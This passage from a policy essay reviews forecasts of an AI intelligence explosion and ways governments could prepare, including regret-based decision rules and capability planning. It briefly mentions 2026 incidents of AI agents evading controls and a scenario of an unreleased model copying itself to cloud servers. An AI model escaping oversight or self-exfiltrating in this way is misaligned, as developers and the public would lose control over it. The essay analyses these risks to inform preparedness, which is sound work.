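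The choice of studies could have biased the result in the other direction, because Uuk and colleagues favoured influential work, and striking demonstrations attract more attention than experiments that find nothing. Three of the six authors also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. Since both facts could have led to a stronger verdict, their modest one is fairly credible as a description of the evidence at the time.

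The evidence is already old, though, because the search for studies ended in August 2025 and covered models released up to the middle of that year. The 2026 incidents, in which agents reached outside systems in real networks, provide the kind of evidence the earlier experiments lacked and make it harder to argue that models evade controls only in artificial settings. They do not show whether a model would seek power or resist correction, the form of loss of control that Uuk and colleagues studied, because an agent might break out just to finish its assigned task.

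Uuk and colleagues conclude that regulators should keep funding better tests, and should neither dismiss the risk nor divert resources from dangers with stronger evidence. That is reasonable advice about research, but a company deciding whether to buy an expensive safeguard also needs to estimate how probable the risk is. It can then use the grade to judge how far to trust that estimate, which is roughly what Glette-Iversen, Aven and Flage recommended.

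## The intelligence explosion: doubted in 2009, a planning case in 2026

Some researchers think that automated AI research, which the EU code's drafters dropped from their compulsory list, could matter more than any of the four risks they kept. If AI systems did most of the work of building better AI systems, years of progress might happen within months, which researchers call an "intelligence explosion". A scientific panel doubted in 2009 that this would happen. In 2025 a small team published a scenario, with dates, of how it might, and in September 2026, 22 researchers, two of whom had sat on the 2009 panel, asked governments to prepare for it.

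The idea comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. He argued in 1965 that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good implicitly assumed each new machine could in turn design a better one. Much of the later dispute is about whether it could, or whether improvements would become harder to find faster than the machines became better at finding them.

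### The AAAI panel

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society for AI researchers, set up the panel in 2008. AAAI lists 25 members, including the chairs, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University. One group worked on the pace of progress and loss of control, another on nearer-term disruption, and a third on ethics and law. After months of discussion by email and phone, 19 of the members met in February 2009 at Asilomar, which the chairs chose partly for its association with the biologists' meeting of 1975.

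In August 2009, Horvitz and Selman reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. They gave no probability and did not say how many panel members held each view. They came closest to giving a reason when they discussed the pace of the field. The biologists of 1975 had faced a fast-moving technique, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" that its researchers found somewhat disappointing.

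Slow progress was good evidence that no explosion was near, but much weaker evidence against Good's argument, which is about what happens once machines can do AI research. Horvitz and Selman did not explain whether the panel doubted that machines would reach that point, or thought that self-improvement would gradually stop after they did. The difference matters because ordinary progress in AI could remove the first doubt without removing the second.

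The panel still recommended some preparation. Members agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex computer systems would be valuable. Some also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish its possible forms. The panel favoured investing in defences against a nearer danger, malicious software that learns about its victims, before anyone had evidence of such attacks.

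These measures required few resources, and a planner who put the chance of an explosion at 1% could have supported all of them. The group's proposal to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely, and to explain why scientists felt comfortable, is harder to defend because the chairs' report contains little of that explanation. A fuller version does not seem to have followed, and Horvitz and Selman (2012) still called the text an interim report when they reprinted it in a book.

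Given what its members knew in 2009, the panel was probably right to consider an explosion unlikely in the following decade. But it did not name any development that should make researchers reconsider. The work on definitions is also unfinished. The 2026 group describes an intelligence explosion as years of progress compressed into months or less, and admits that this is hard to define precisely enough to measure. Some economists use the term only for a mathematical extreme in which AI capabilities become infinite in a finite time.

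### A story with dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) took the opposite approach and described one future in detail. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the team's material in a livelier style. A fictional company, OpenBrain, concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. Its systems take over coding and then research, and they advance from fully automating coding to superintelligence over roughly the course of 2027. The British government's Take-Off scenario begins in much the same way but was not offered as a prediction, whereas Kokotajlo and colleagues said their goal was "predictive accuracy".

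The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing to an ending. Then they threw the draft away and did it again. They drew on trends, comments from more than 100 people, and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis in assigned roles. The first ending is a race between countries and companies. The team later added a more hopeful ending, which starts from roughly the same premises but has developers slow down.

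*AI 2027* describes a specific scenario because its team found most claims about the future too vague to check. Writing out the whole sequence of events also made them notice questions and connections they had missed. Eli Lifland, a member of the team, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a vague account is more likely to be true, but that it is still worth working through a specific one that is unlikely.

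The title misled some readers about the date. In November 2025 the team added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year when they published, and that their median dates were somewhat later. Both can be true, because someone might give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still think there is a 70% chance the event will come after 2028. A government that read the title as "probably by 2027" would have prepared for a date earlier than the team's median.

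### Why detail persuades

Every added detail makes a story less likely to come true as written. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%, even though each step seems likely when a reader considers them one at a time.

People tend to judge a detailed scenario more likely than a general one that includes it. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that such a break would follow. The second group gave the higher estimate. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock described a related problem with scenario exercises.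 Experts who worked through detailed scenarios raised their estimates so much that their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. The more open-minded experts were more susceptible to this error.

Lifland's reply is sound within limits, because planners rarely need the whole scenario to come true. If a measure depends on only two of the ten steps, and each has an 80% chance, the relevant probability is 64%. For example, requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does would be useful whether the leading company was one month or nine months ahead of its rivals. Planners have to identify the steps a measure depends on and estimate the probability of only those.

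This does not answer Tetlock's point about what scenarios do to a reader's judgment. Kokotajlo and colleagues encouraged others to write competing scenarios and planned to offer prizes for the best. That should help, since a reader persuaded by three incompatible stories has reason to distrust that reaction. But Tetlock's results suggest that several vivid stories might inflate several estimates at once. Scenario writers would do better to collect readers' estimates before showing them any story.

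Kokotajlo had some reason to trust the method. His 2021 scenario of the next five years correctly predicted export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* also lists some misses. He predicted the export controls for mid-2024, but they came in late 2022, and the rise he predicted in AI-written propaganda did not happen. One good scenario is modest evidence, because many people write about the future and readers remember the few who did well.

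### How the 2025 predictions turned out

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded the first nine months of its own scenario. It compared how fast each measure had moved with the scenario and concluded that quantitative progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. It judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on pace.

| Measure | AI 2027 | Outcome |
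|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults | 85% by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date of a $500 billion company valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% figure depends on how one combines the measures. The team averaged by category because almost half of the individual predictions concerned computing power. Averaging all the predictions directly gives 75%. Progress on time horizons was slightly ahead of schedule according to a corrected forecast, but a third behind according to the graph the team originally published, which contained an error.

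At 65% of the original pace, events the story placed in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The team also expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The team deserves credit for making predictions that could fail and for publishing the failures. Neither the AAAI panel nor the British scenarios made such checking easy. But the grades are a weak test of the claims that matter most. Several of the successful predictions described things that were already true in April 2025, as the team admitted in one case, and every prediction graded so far covers the period before AI dramatically speeds up research in the scenario. A forecaster who expected steady progress and no explosion could have earned a similar grade. The team thought that even by the end of 2026 it would be hard to tell with much confidence whether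 the acceleration would begin in 2027.

### The feedback argument in 2026

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes the case without a storyline. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, along with economists, a philosopher and policy specialists. Horvitz and Sheila McIlraith had both served on the AAAI panel. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026).

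They concentrate on software, meaning better algorithms, data and research methods on existing chips. New chips take years to make, but a company can use an improved AI system in its own research almost immediately. As the systems do more of the research, they produce better systems, which do still more of it.

The extra workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, each day. In one set of tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens would amount to 20 million researcher-days of work every day, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a system as good as a top researcher would need no more computing power than today's systems.

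More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues describe the balance with a standard model from economics:

growth rate of software quality = constant × *A*^(λ − β)

Here *A* is the quality of the software, λ measures how much extra research labour helps, and β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. The formula applies once AI does all the research, so that research labour rises in proportion to *A*. If λ is greater than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Progress therefore accelerates only if the ratio λ/β, which they call *r*, is above 1.

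Earlier studies of three areas of AI research gave central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. Using the averages, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today.

A small change in the assumptions reverses the result. If β were 1.6 and λ stayed at 1.40, *r* would be about 0.88. Each doubling would then take 15% longer than the last, and nine doublings would take more than six years. This value of *r* is well within the 90% ranges for two of the three areas, which run from 0.73 to 2.09 and from 0.38 to 2.71. The estimates may also be too high, because they come from years when computing power was growing quickly and may include gains that came from hardware rather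 than software. They could also be too low, for example because they leave out improvements made after a model's main training.

Chan and colleagues discuss other obstacles and are open about how little anyone knows about them:

| Obstacle | How it could slow the loop | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Ideas need large experiments to test them | Mixed; the loop fails if experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs |
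| Data | Internet text grows too slowly after 2028 | AI can generate its own practice material in coding and mathematics, but perhaps not in biology |
| Tasks that resist automation | People become the slowest part of the process | One theoretical study; no data on which tasks will resist |
| Slow processes | A training run can take three months or more | No direct evidence |

They conclude that there is "a coherent pathway" to an explosion and that it is consistent with the evidence. This standard combines causal coherence with the weak form of the evidence test, and is much the same as the one the OECD team used for its trajectories. They give no probability for the explosion itself.

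### Evidence from inside the companies

AI systems do much more AI research than they did in 2025. Chan and colleagues report that the share of approved code at Anthropic written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Writing code is only part of this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* distinguishes engineering from research, which people have usually considered harder to automate. In research, an automated system wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference, where standards can be laxer than for the main programme. But GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

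Anthropic estimates that AI completed 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. The company acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings, and outsiders cannot repeat the measurement. Because Anthropic sells AI to programmers, it has some interest in reporting a high number, though a high number could also lead to regulation.

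Even if the 26% is accurate, it does not mean that research has become much faster. Suppose the figure is a share of the time people would have needed, and AI now does that part instantly while the rest takes as long as before. Research would then be 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. AI would have to do half of the work to double the pace, and 90% to increase it tenfold. The gain could be larger because AI also helps with the remaining 74%, or smaller if people must spend time checking AI's output.

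Anthropic similarly said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). A few months earlier, staff surveyed for one of its models had estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. The estimates probably differ partly because staff can write code faster but still have to wait for experiments. People also judge their own speed badly. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers worked more slowly when they could use the AI tools of that time, although they believed the tools had sped them up.

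METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey, which it thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, wording and broad questions. METR also said that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI automated all of it.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) is the best attempt to measure the loop. It examines when AI progress would keep accelerating without more computing power or human staff. Chan and colleagues accept that this is necessary for a software-driven explosion.

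The calculation uses Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. In past data, doubling the efficiency of algorithms raised scores on the index by about 4.5 points. If each point made AI research about 15% more productive, 4.5 points would roughly double research output. Algorithms have improved about in proportion to research effort, so the next doubling would then take about as long as the last. Above 15%, each doubling would take less time than the one before.

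Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual gain by spreading the fourfold figure from Anthropic's staff over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and the later Claude Opus 4.8. The result is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold, and they consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. If AI had only doubled productivity, the gain would be about 4% per point.

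But 9% is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. If all the improvement had come from the last eight points and none from the first eight, the recent figure would be about 19%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues treat their result as a rough calculation and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their finding therefore contradicts the claim that the explosion has begun, but is consistent with the view of Chan and colleagues that the gains are below the threshold and probably approaching it. The two groups commented on each other's work, so their agreement is not independent.

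Cunningham and colleagues add that AI might improve quickly at "narrow" tasks with clear scores, such as making training more efficient, without improving as much at the broader skills that change an economy. Officials who relied on unemployment or economic growth figures to detect an explosion might therefore notice it late.

### Proposals for governments

Chan and colleagues divide their proposals into three groups. The first would give governments a better view of what happens inside companies. Companies would report how much of their research AI does, how fast algorithms are improving, how they divide spending between people and computing power, and how they supervise AI researchers. Governments might also place outside auditors in the companies.

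The second group is meant to slow or direct an explosion. It includes safety conditions for further development, limits on how fast capabilities may increase, isolated computer networks for risky work, and ways to pause particular projects in data centres. Countries would also develop ways to check whether others were keeping to an agreement. The third group would help society adapt through emergency plans, faster government decisions, medical defences, and legal safeguards against officials who use AI to seize power.

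The case for reporting is the easiest to accept, because reporting costs little compared with the spending it covers and would produce the data that both Chan and Cunningham lack. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) caution that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, so officials should not assume that better indicators will resolve the uncertainty. A limit on the growth of capabilities would do far more harm than reporting if the explosion never comes, because it would delay medical and scientific benefits. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could abuse such powers to hold back every company except a favoured one.

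Some advocates would go further. In July 2026, the AI 2027 team, who had said their story was not a recommendation, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of this approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because businesses and public services are slow to change how they work and to trust a new tool with important tasks. They would rather make society resilient, for example by strengthening cyber defences and helping institutions absorb shocks. They distrust measures designed for sudden superintelligence, especially restrictions on who may develop powerful models, because these could concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone dependent on controls that might fail.

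Their argument is strong for the economy at large, and Chan and colleagues concede that experiments, supply chains and regulation could stop even superhuman AI from speeding up technology very much. The argument is weaker inside AI companies, which adopt their own systems at once and can measure the results. A model could also escape its developers' control before any customer had used it, as the incidents of 2026 suggest. Resilience would then limit the damage but would not keep the developers in control.

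The two sides could agree on much in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor support more transparency and research to reduce uncertainty, and the third group of proposals is largely about resilience. The two sides disagree about whether governments should prepare powers to slow AI development, and the answer depends heavily on how likely one thinks an explosion is.

### What cannot wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that we can leave only some of the problems an intelligence explosion would create for superintelligent AI to solve, even if it could solve them better than we can. Other problems arise before such AI is able to help, or have to be dealt with while an opportunity is still open. For example, two countries that do not know which of them will lead in AI may both accept a rule that limits the winner's power. Once one is clearly ahead,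 it has less reason to agree.

MacAskill and Moorhouse list many challenges besides loss of control, including new weapons, the seizure of power by whoever controls AI, the rights of digital beings and claims to resources in space. A government could not prepare for all of these at once, but it could choose by how long each measure takes to set up. In Chan and colleagues' central calculation, progress becomes ten times faster within about 17 months of full automation. Work on a law or an international inspection system that takes three years to set up would therefore have to begin well before automation was complete. A temporary tax credit for safety research could wait, because a government might be able to introduce it in a few months. Claims to resources in space can probably wait longer than the means to check a data centre, unless an agreement on them is easy to reach now and would not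 be possible later.

### What changed experts' minds

Good's argument has barely changed since 1965, so the argument alone is unlikely to have persuaded people who doubted it in 2009. But the evidence for its first premise, that machines could do AI research, has changed. The AAAI panel met when researchers found progress disappointing. By 2026, companies were using AI to write most of their code and were openly trying to automate the rest of the work.

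The second premise, that self-improvement would continue once it started, still rests on models with uncertain parameters. Nobody has observed a fully automated research programme, and the main quantitative study finds the loop too weak so far to sustain itself. The panel's first possible doubt is therefore much weaker than it was in 2009, but its second is not.

The AAAI panel in 2009 also asked a different question. It considered whether an explosion was likely, while Chan and colleagues ask what would follow if one happened and whether the possibility is serious enough to prepare for. Someone who thinks an explosion unlikely could sign both documents. Horvitz and McIlraith signed the later paper, which shows that they now consider an explosion a matter for governments, but not how far their estimates have moved. The 2009 panel consisted of AI researchers with a broad range of interests,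 while many of the 2026 group had already warned publicly about advanced AI or worked on its risks.

Expert opinion as a whole has moved less than that list of authors suggests. In a survey AAAI reported in March 2025, 76% of 475 researchers thought scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. That survey predates the evidence from 2026, and its question was narrower than whether an explosion will happen by any method. In another survey, from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective computing power, which combines chips and algorithms, would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Clark, by contrast, gave a 60% chance in May 2026 that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end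 of 2028.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that such disagreements are mostly about how technology has changed and will change societies, and less about AI systems. That fits the dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor quite well, since both sides can accept the same benchmark results and still expect AI's effects in different decades. It fits the dispute over *r* less well, because the companies already hold some of the missing data on staff, experiments and computing power, and could narrow the disagreement by publishing it.

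## Preparing capabilities instead of picking a future

Experts may still disagree about an intelligence explosion when governments have to decide what to do about one. An official can make some progress without settling the dispute by asking what the government would need to be able to do. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased AI model that copies itself to rented cloud computers. Nobody knows how likely this is, but an official can find out today who would notice, which agency would take charge, and whether anyone has the legal power to make the cloud company shut the computers down. If nobody does, the official has found a gap, and the missing power might also help in several other emergencies.

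Planners call this kind of ability a capability. Defence and disaster agencies already plan by capability. They write a varied set of scenarios, list the abilities each would require, and build those that would help in many scenarios or matter most in the severe ones. The approach draws on robust decision making, a method RAND researchers developed for problems where people cannot agree on the odds.

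### Looking for the futures in which a plan fails

Analysts usually start with a prediction and look for the plan that suits it best. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a method that reverses this order. Analysts start with a plan, often the one an agency already has, and use a computer model to calculate how it would perform under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. They then look for what the failures have in common, revise the plan and test it again. They repeat this until the people responsible accept the remaining weaknesses or decide that removing them would cost too much.

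A water agency in Southern California used the method in 2007. Its existing plan relied on large increases in groundwater and recycled water and did not account for climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases, with different assumptions about the climate, the price of imported water and how well the agency carried out its projects. In about 120 cases, the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate. The plan did badly when three things happened together: rainfall dropped by at least 10%, less of it reached the underground reserves, and climate change reduced imports more than expected.

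The agency then considered a version with the same initial investments but a review every five years. It would take corrective action if the projected gap between supply and demand exceeded a set threshold. This change alone cut the number of costly cases from about 120 to about 30. Lempert and colleagues had argued in their 2003 study that robust plans are often adaptive in this way. The agency chose the adaptive version with some extra recycling and water storage. This plan left 25 costly cases and won support even from customers who doubted climate change.

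These counts are not probabilities. If RAND had included more dry cases, the original plan would have failed more often, whatever the real climate does. The pattern of failure is a more reliable result, and the agency learned from it what to monitor.

RAND also used the method to work out what someone would have to believe to reject a policy. In 2007 Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee that helped insurers cover terrorism. Analysts varied 17 assumptions and found that two mattered most: the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and how much Congress would pay uninsured owners afterwards. Two government agencies had assumed that Congress would pay nothing, and concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. Under almost any other assumption about Congress, it would save taxpayers money. Members of Congress could therefore support renewal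 without agreeing on a forecast.

Planners for AI have no equivalent of the water model, so they cannot calculate how a shutdown law would perform in a thousand futures. They have to estimate most of the numbers using their own judgment. They also need a rule for choosing between plans that do best in different futures.

### Regret and the choice of rule

Suppose officials have estimated the cost of each of three policies in three futures, including both the cost of preparing and the damage that would still occur.

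| Policy | Slowdown | Continued progress | Take-off | Worst cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 40 | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| Modest preparation | 10 | 15 | 55 | 55 | 25 |
| Full preparation | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Regret is the cost of a choice minus the lowest possible cost in the future that occurs. The lowest possible costs in the three futures are 0, 15 and 30. Modest preparation therefore has regrets of 10, 0 and 25, waiting has regrets of 0, 25 and 70, and full preparation has regrets of 30, 15 and 0.

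A planner who wants to minimize the largest regret will choose modest preparation, while one who wants to limit the worst cost will choose full preparation, which never costs more than 30. Neither needs probabilities to decide. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses the least-regret rule to rank climate policies across 100 model structures because experts do not agree on how likely each part is to be correct.

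*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes the rule of limiting the worst outcome as often too conservative. In the example, a planner who follows it ignores the 30 that full preparation wastes if AI progress slows. But if part of the cost of 55 in a take-off came from permanent damage, such as losing control of critical systems, a government could reasonably insist on the cautious rule. The choice is a value judgment about how much waste to accept to avoid the worst outcome, and further research on AI will not settle it.

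Rough probabilities can still help. Full preparation is cheaper on average than modest preparation only if the chance of a take-off is above about 38% to 44%, depending on how likely the other two futures are. Waiting is cheapest on average only if the chance of a slowdown is above about 71% to 82%. If neither chance is that high, modest preparation has the lowest average cost.

Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change the result of the least-regret rule. Suppose officials add a crash programme that costs 15 in a take-off and 60 in the other two futures. Its largest regret is 60, so no one following the rule would pick it. But it cuts the lowest possible cost in a take-off from 30 to 15, which raises the largest regret of modest preparation to 40. Full preparation becomes the recommended policy because its largest regret is still 30. A department could get the answer it wanted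 by adding or removing options, so reviewers should check the list of options as carefully as the costs.

### A pilot for AI crises

In August 2026 Mengesha and colleagues published a small trial of capability-based planning for AI, covering four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological threats and AI-enabled cyberattacks.

For each class, the team chose three axes with two states each. For loss of control, the axes were whether a few actors or many have the capability, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself. The team looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight resulting combinations and, if several fitted, kept the most severe. British officials had eliminated most of their 32 combinations to arrive at five AI worlds, but this team tried to keep all 32 of its own. It fell slightly short, since the paper refers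 to 28 scenarios in one place and 29 in another.

The team defined a capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing a model or restoring infrastructure, and listed 65 of them. Raters put each capability through three yes-or-no gates for each scenario:

- Does the scenario create a need for it?
- Could a competent government use it in time without having prepared?
- Would the response fail without it?

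Raters then scored each capability's effectiveness and harmful side effects from 1 to 3. The team tried five decision rules that a government might adopt, rather than adding the ratings into a total. A total would have let high effectiveness make up for severe side effects.

| Rule | When a capability counts in a scenario |
|---|---|
| No regret | It helps at least partly and has no severe side effects |
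| Decisive only | It changes the course of the crisis and has no severe side effects |
| Do no harm | It helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst case | As for load-bearing, but only in scenarios that threaten human survival |

Most of the rules produced nearly the same ranking. Two broad capabilities, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked at or near the top almost every time. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that, if this result holds up, a government could act before agreeing on how likely a crisis is or how much risk it will accept.

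The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rules overlap. Any capability that passes "do no harm" also passes "no regret", and any that passes "worst case" also passes "load-bearing". A capability that helps only partly can pass four of the five rules, but not "decisive only", which gave a different ranking. Mobilising institutions passed that rule in about one of the 28 scenarios (4%). Cutting off AI systems already in use passed in about nine (32%), the highest figure. A government would still have to decide whether it wants capabilities that help a little in many crises or a lot in a few.

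The ranking is also based on little data. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating itself. Rating all 65 against 28 scenarios would involve 1,820 pairs, with up to five judgments for each. The team says it considers the ranking tentative, and it presents the pilot as a demonstration of the method.

Its "no regret" label can also mislead, because it leaves out the cost of preparing. In the worked example, full preparation has a regret of 30 in a slowdown because it costs money that nobody needed to spend. In the pilot, a capability can count as "no regret" however much it costs to build. The ranking can help officials decide which capabilities to examine first, but not which are worth buying.

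Two of the team's suggestions would require very few resources. A government could name in advance the institution that would lead the response to each type of AI crisis. It could also check whether officials have working contacts with AI companies, their suppliers and foreign regulators. Britain reviewed all 23 of its national response capabilities in 2026, but according to the team it has not made any institution responsible for working out what AI crises would require. Even an official who doubts that such a crisis will happen could support assigning that responsibility.

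### The scenario library is still a choice

Capability planners avoid ranking futures by likelihood, but they still have to decide which scenarios go into the library. Mengesha and colleagues note that in the mid-2000s the US government derived a national list of target capabilities from 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which were about terrorism. A capability useful only against terrorists would have counted in 80% of the scenarios, compared with 20% for one useful only in the other three. The list could therefore favour terrorism without anyone claiming that it was four times as likely as everything else. The scenarios also kept shaping the list long after the threats had changed.

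Filling every combination of chosen axes only partly solves this problem. The pilot has as many scenarios for concentration of power as for cyberattacks, so a planner who counts scenarios treats the two as equally important. It has no class for mass unemployment, dependence on AI or the collapse of a major AI company. The team chose classes with clear trigger events or tangible harms, which suits crisis response but leaves out slower damage. The team acknowledges that a different team would have chosen a different set, and that without explicit weights, the mix of scenarios in the library implicitly weights the risks.

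As a check, the team compared its scenarios with the British government's five AI worlds for 2030. Every scenario could occur in at least two of them, but only about 14% fitted the slowdown in Slow Burn, and most fitted Take-Off better. This comparison was only a first pass by the same small team. If it is right, a government that built every capability in the library would have little use for most of them in a slowdown. The comparison therefore supports building the cheap capabilities now, but the likelihood of a slowdown still matters for the expensive ones.

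The library would be easier to trust if people who expect slow progress wrote some of the scenarios. Officials could also recalculate the ranking with one class removed at a time. If a capability stays near the top whichever class is missing, its high ranking does not depend on including any one class.

### Demanding scenarios and when to reconsider

Another way to choose scenarios for a library is to set a test that each must pass. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted under human direction, recommends scenarios that are "plausible, consequential, and demanding of preparation". It notes that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. The third condition is useful because it excludes severe events that existing services could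 handle and directs attention to capabilities that take a long time to build.

The RAND researchers argue that planning for demanding scenarios often produces tools that also work in easier ones. This is true of many tools, such as spare hospital beds, but not all. Because Britain planned for a severe influenza pandemic, it lacked the testing and contact tracing that might have slowed a less deadly disease. Planners therefore need scenarios that differ in kind as well as in severity.

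Sarma and colleagues also discuss the common argument that preparing too little would be much worse than preparing too much. They accept it for measures such as testing for dangerous capabilities, but warn that people can use it to justify almost any precaution. Early rules may favour large companies, slow useful research or obstruct defensive uses of AI, and these losses are hard to see because nobody can count products that were never developed. A regret table at least includes these losses, listing the harm from unnecessary preparation beside the harm from being unprepared.

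Because forecasts may be wrong, the researchers want officials to agree on triggers, which are observable signs that set off a review or a prepared measure. They give two examples of signs that should make people who expect slow progress reconsider:

- AI systems complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own.
- AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

Both signs are currently hard to measure. METR considers its time horizons unreliable above 16 hours, far short of several weeks. Anthropic's figure of 26% for August 2026 covers one company and relies on ratings by its own models. Unless officials decide in advance who will measure and which definition to use, companies and regulators could argue for months about whether AI has passed the threshold.

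Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that automatically set off a policy response. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that researchers expected to remain difficult for years, yet no single result has caused a major change in policy. They would use indicators to guide regular reassessment, because experts will dispute what a threshold means and the right response will depend on the circumstances. That is a reasonable objection to automatic bans, but officials can easily ignore a sign that has no agreed consequence. The American swine flu programme continued in 1976 partly because nobody had agreed what evidence would stop it. One compromise is a trigger that requires officials to hold a review by a fixed date and publish their decision, but leaves the decision to them.

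A trigger also has to leave enough time to act. Suppose officials start building a capability when AI can complete tasks that take a person two weeks, or about 80 working hours. METR estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete has recently doubled every 129 days. At that pace, AI would reach tasks of about 1,000 hours, or six months' work, roughly 15 months later. A capability that takes two years to build would not be ready by then. Officials would have to set the trigger earlier or complete the slowest steps, such as passing a law and training staff, before the trigger is reached.

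The right sign to act on also depends on the measure. The RAND researchers would base security measures on what AI can do in tests before a company releases it, because acting only after it is widely used could be too late. Support for displaced workers can follow evidence from the labour market, but governments need years to set up the systems that deliver it, so they have to start some of that work before unemployment rises.

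### Asking insurers to price imagined disasters

Capability planners can rank abilities without estimating losses, but a finance ministry will want to know roughly what losses the spending would prevent. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to produce such estimates. The method starts from an existing exercise in which the American government asks insurers to calculate their losses from an imagined terrorist attack. In one version, a car bomb spreads radioactive material from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a particular day. The instructions specify the wind, the affected area and the types of insurance to consider.

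For AI, an agency would write a similarly detailed story of a disaster. Underwriters, specialists who assess risks for insurers, would estimate how often such an event might happen and how much damage it would do. The agency would combine their figures with estimates for disasters that have already occurred, publish the result, and repeat the process with a new story about a danger that had not been imagined before.

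Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cause 500 units of loss, so the expected loss is 10 units a year. An analyst who doesn't speculate systematically might notice only 30% of this danger and estimate the expected loss at 3 units. Carpenter and colleagues use a more general version of this calculation to argue that speculation corrects a tendency to underestimate new risks. But they assume in their model that underwriters' loss estimates are right on average, so the model can't show that real underwriters would get them right.

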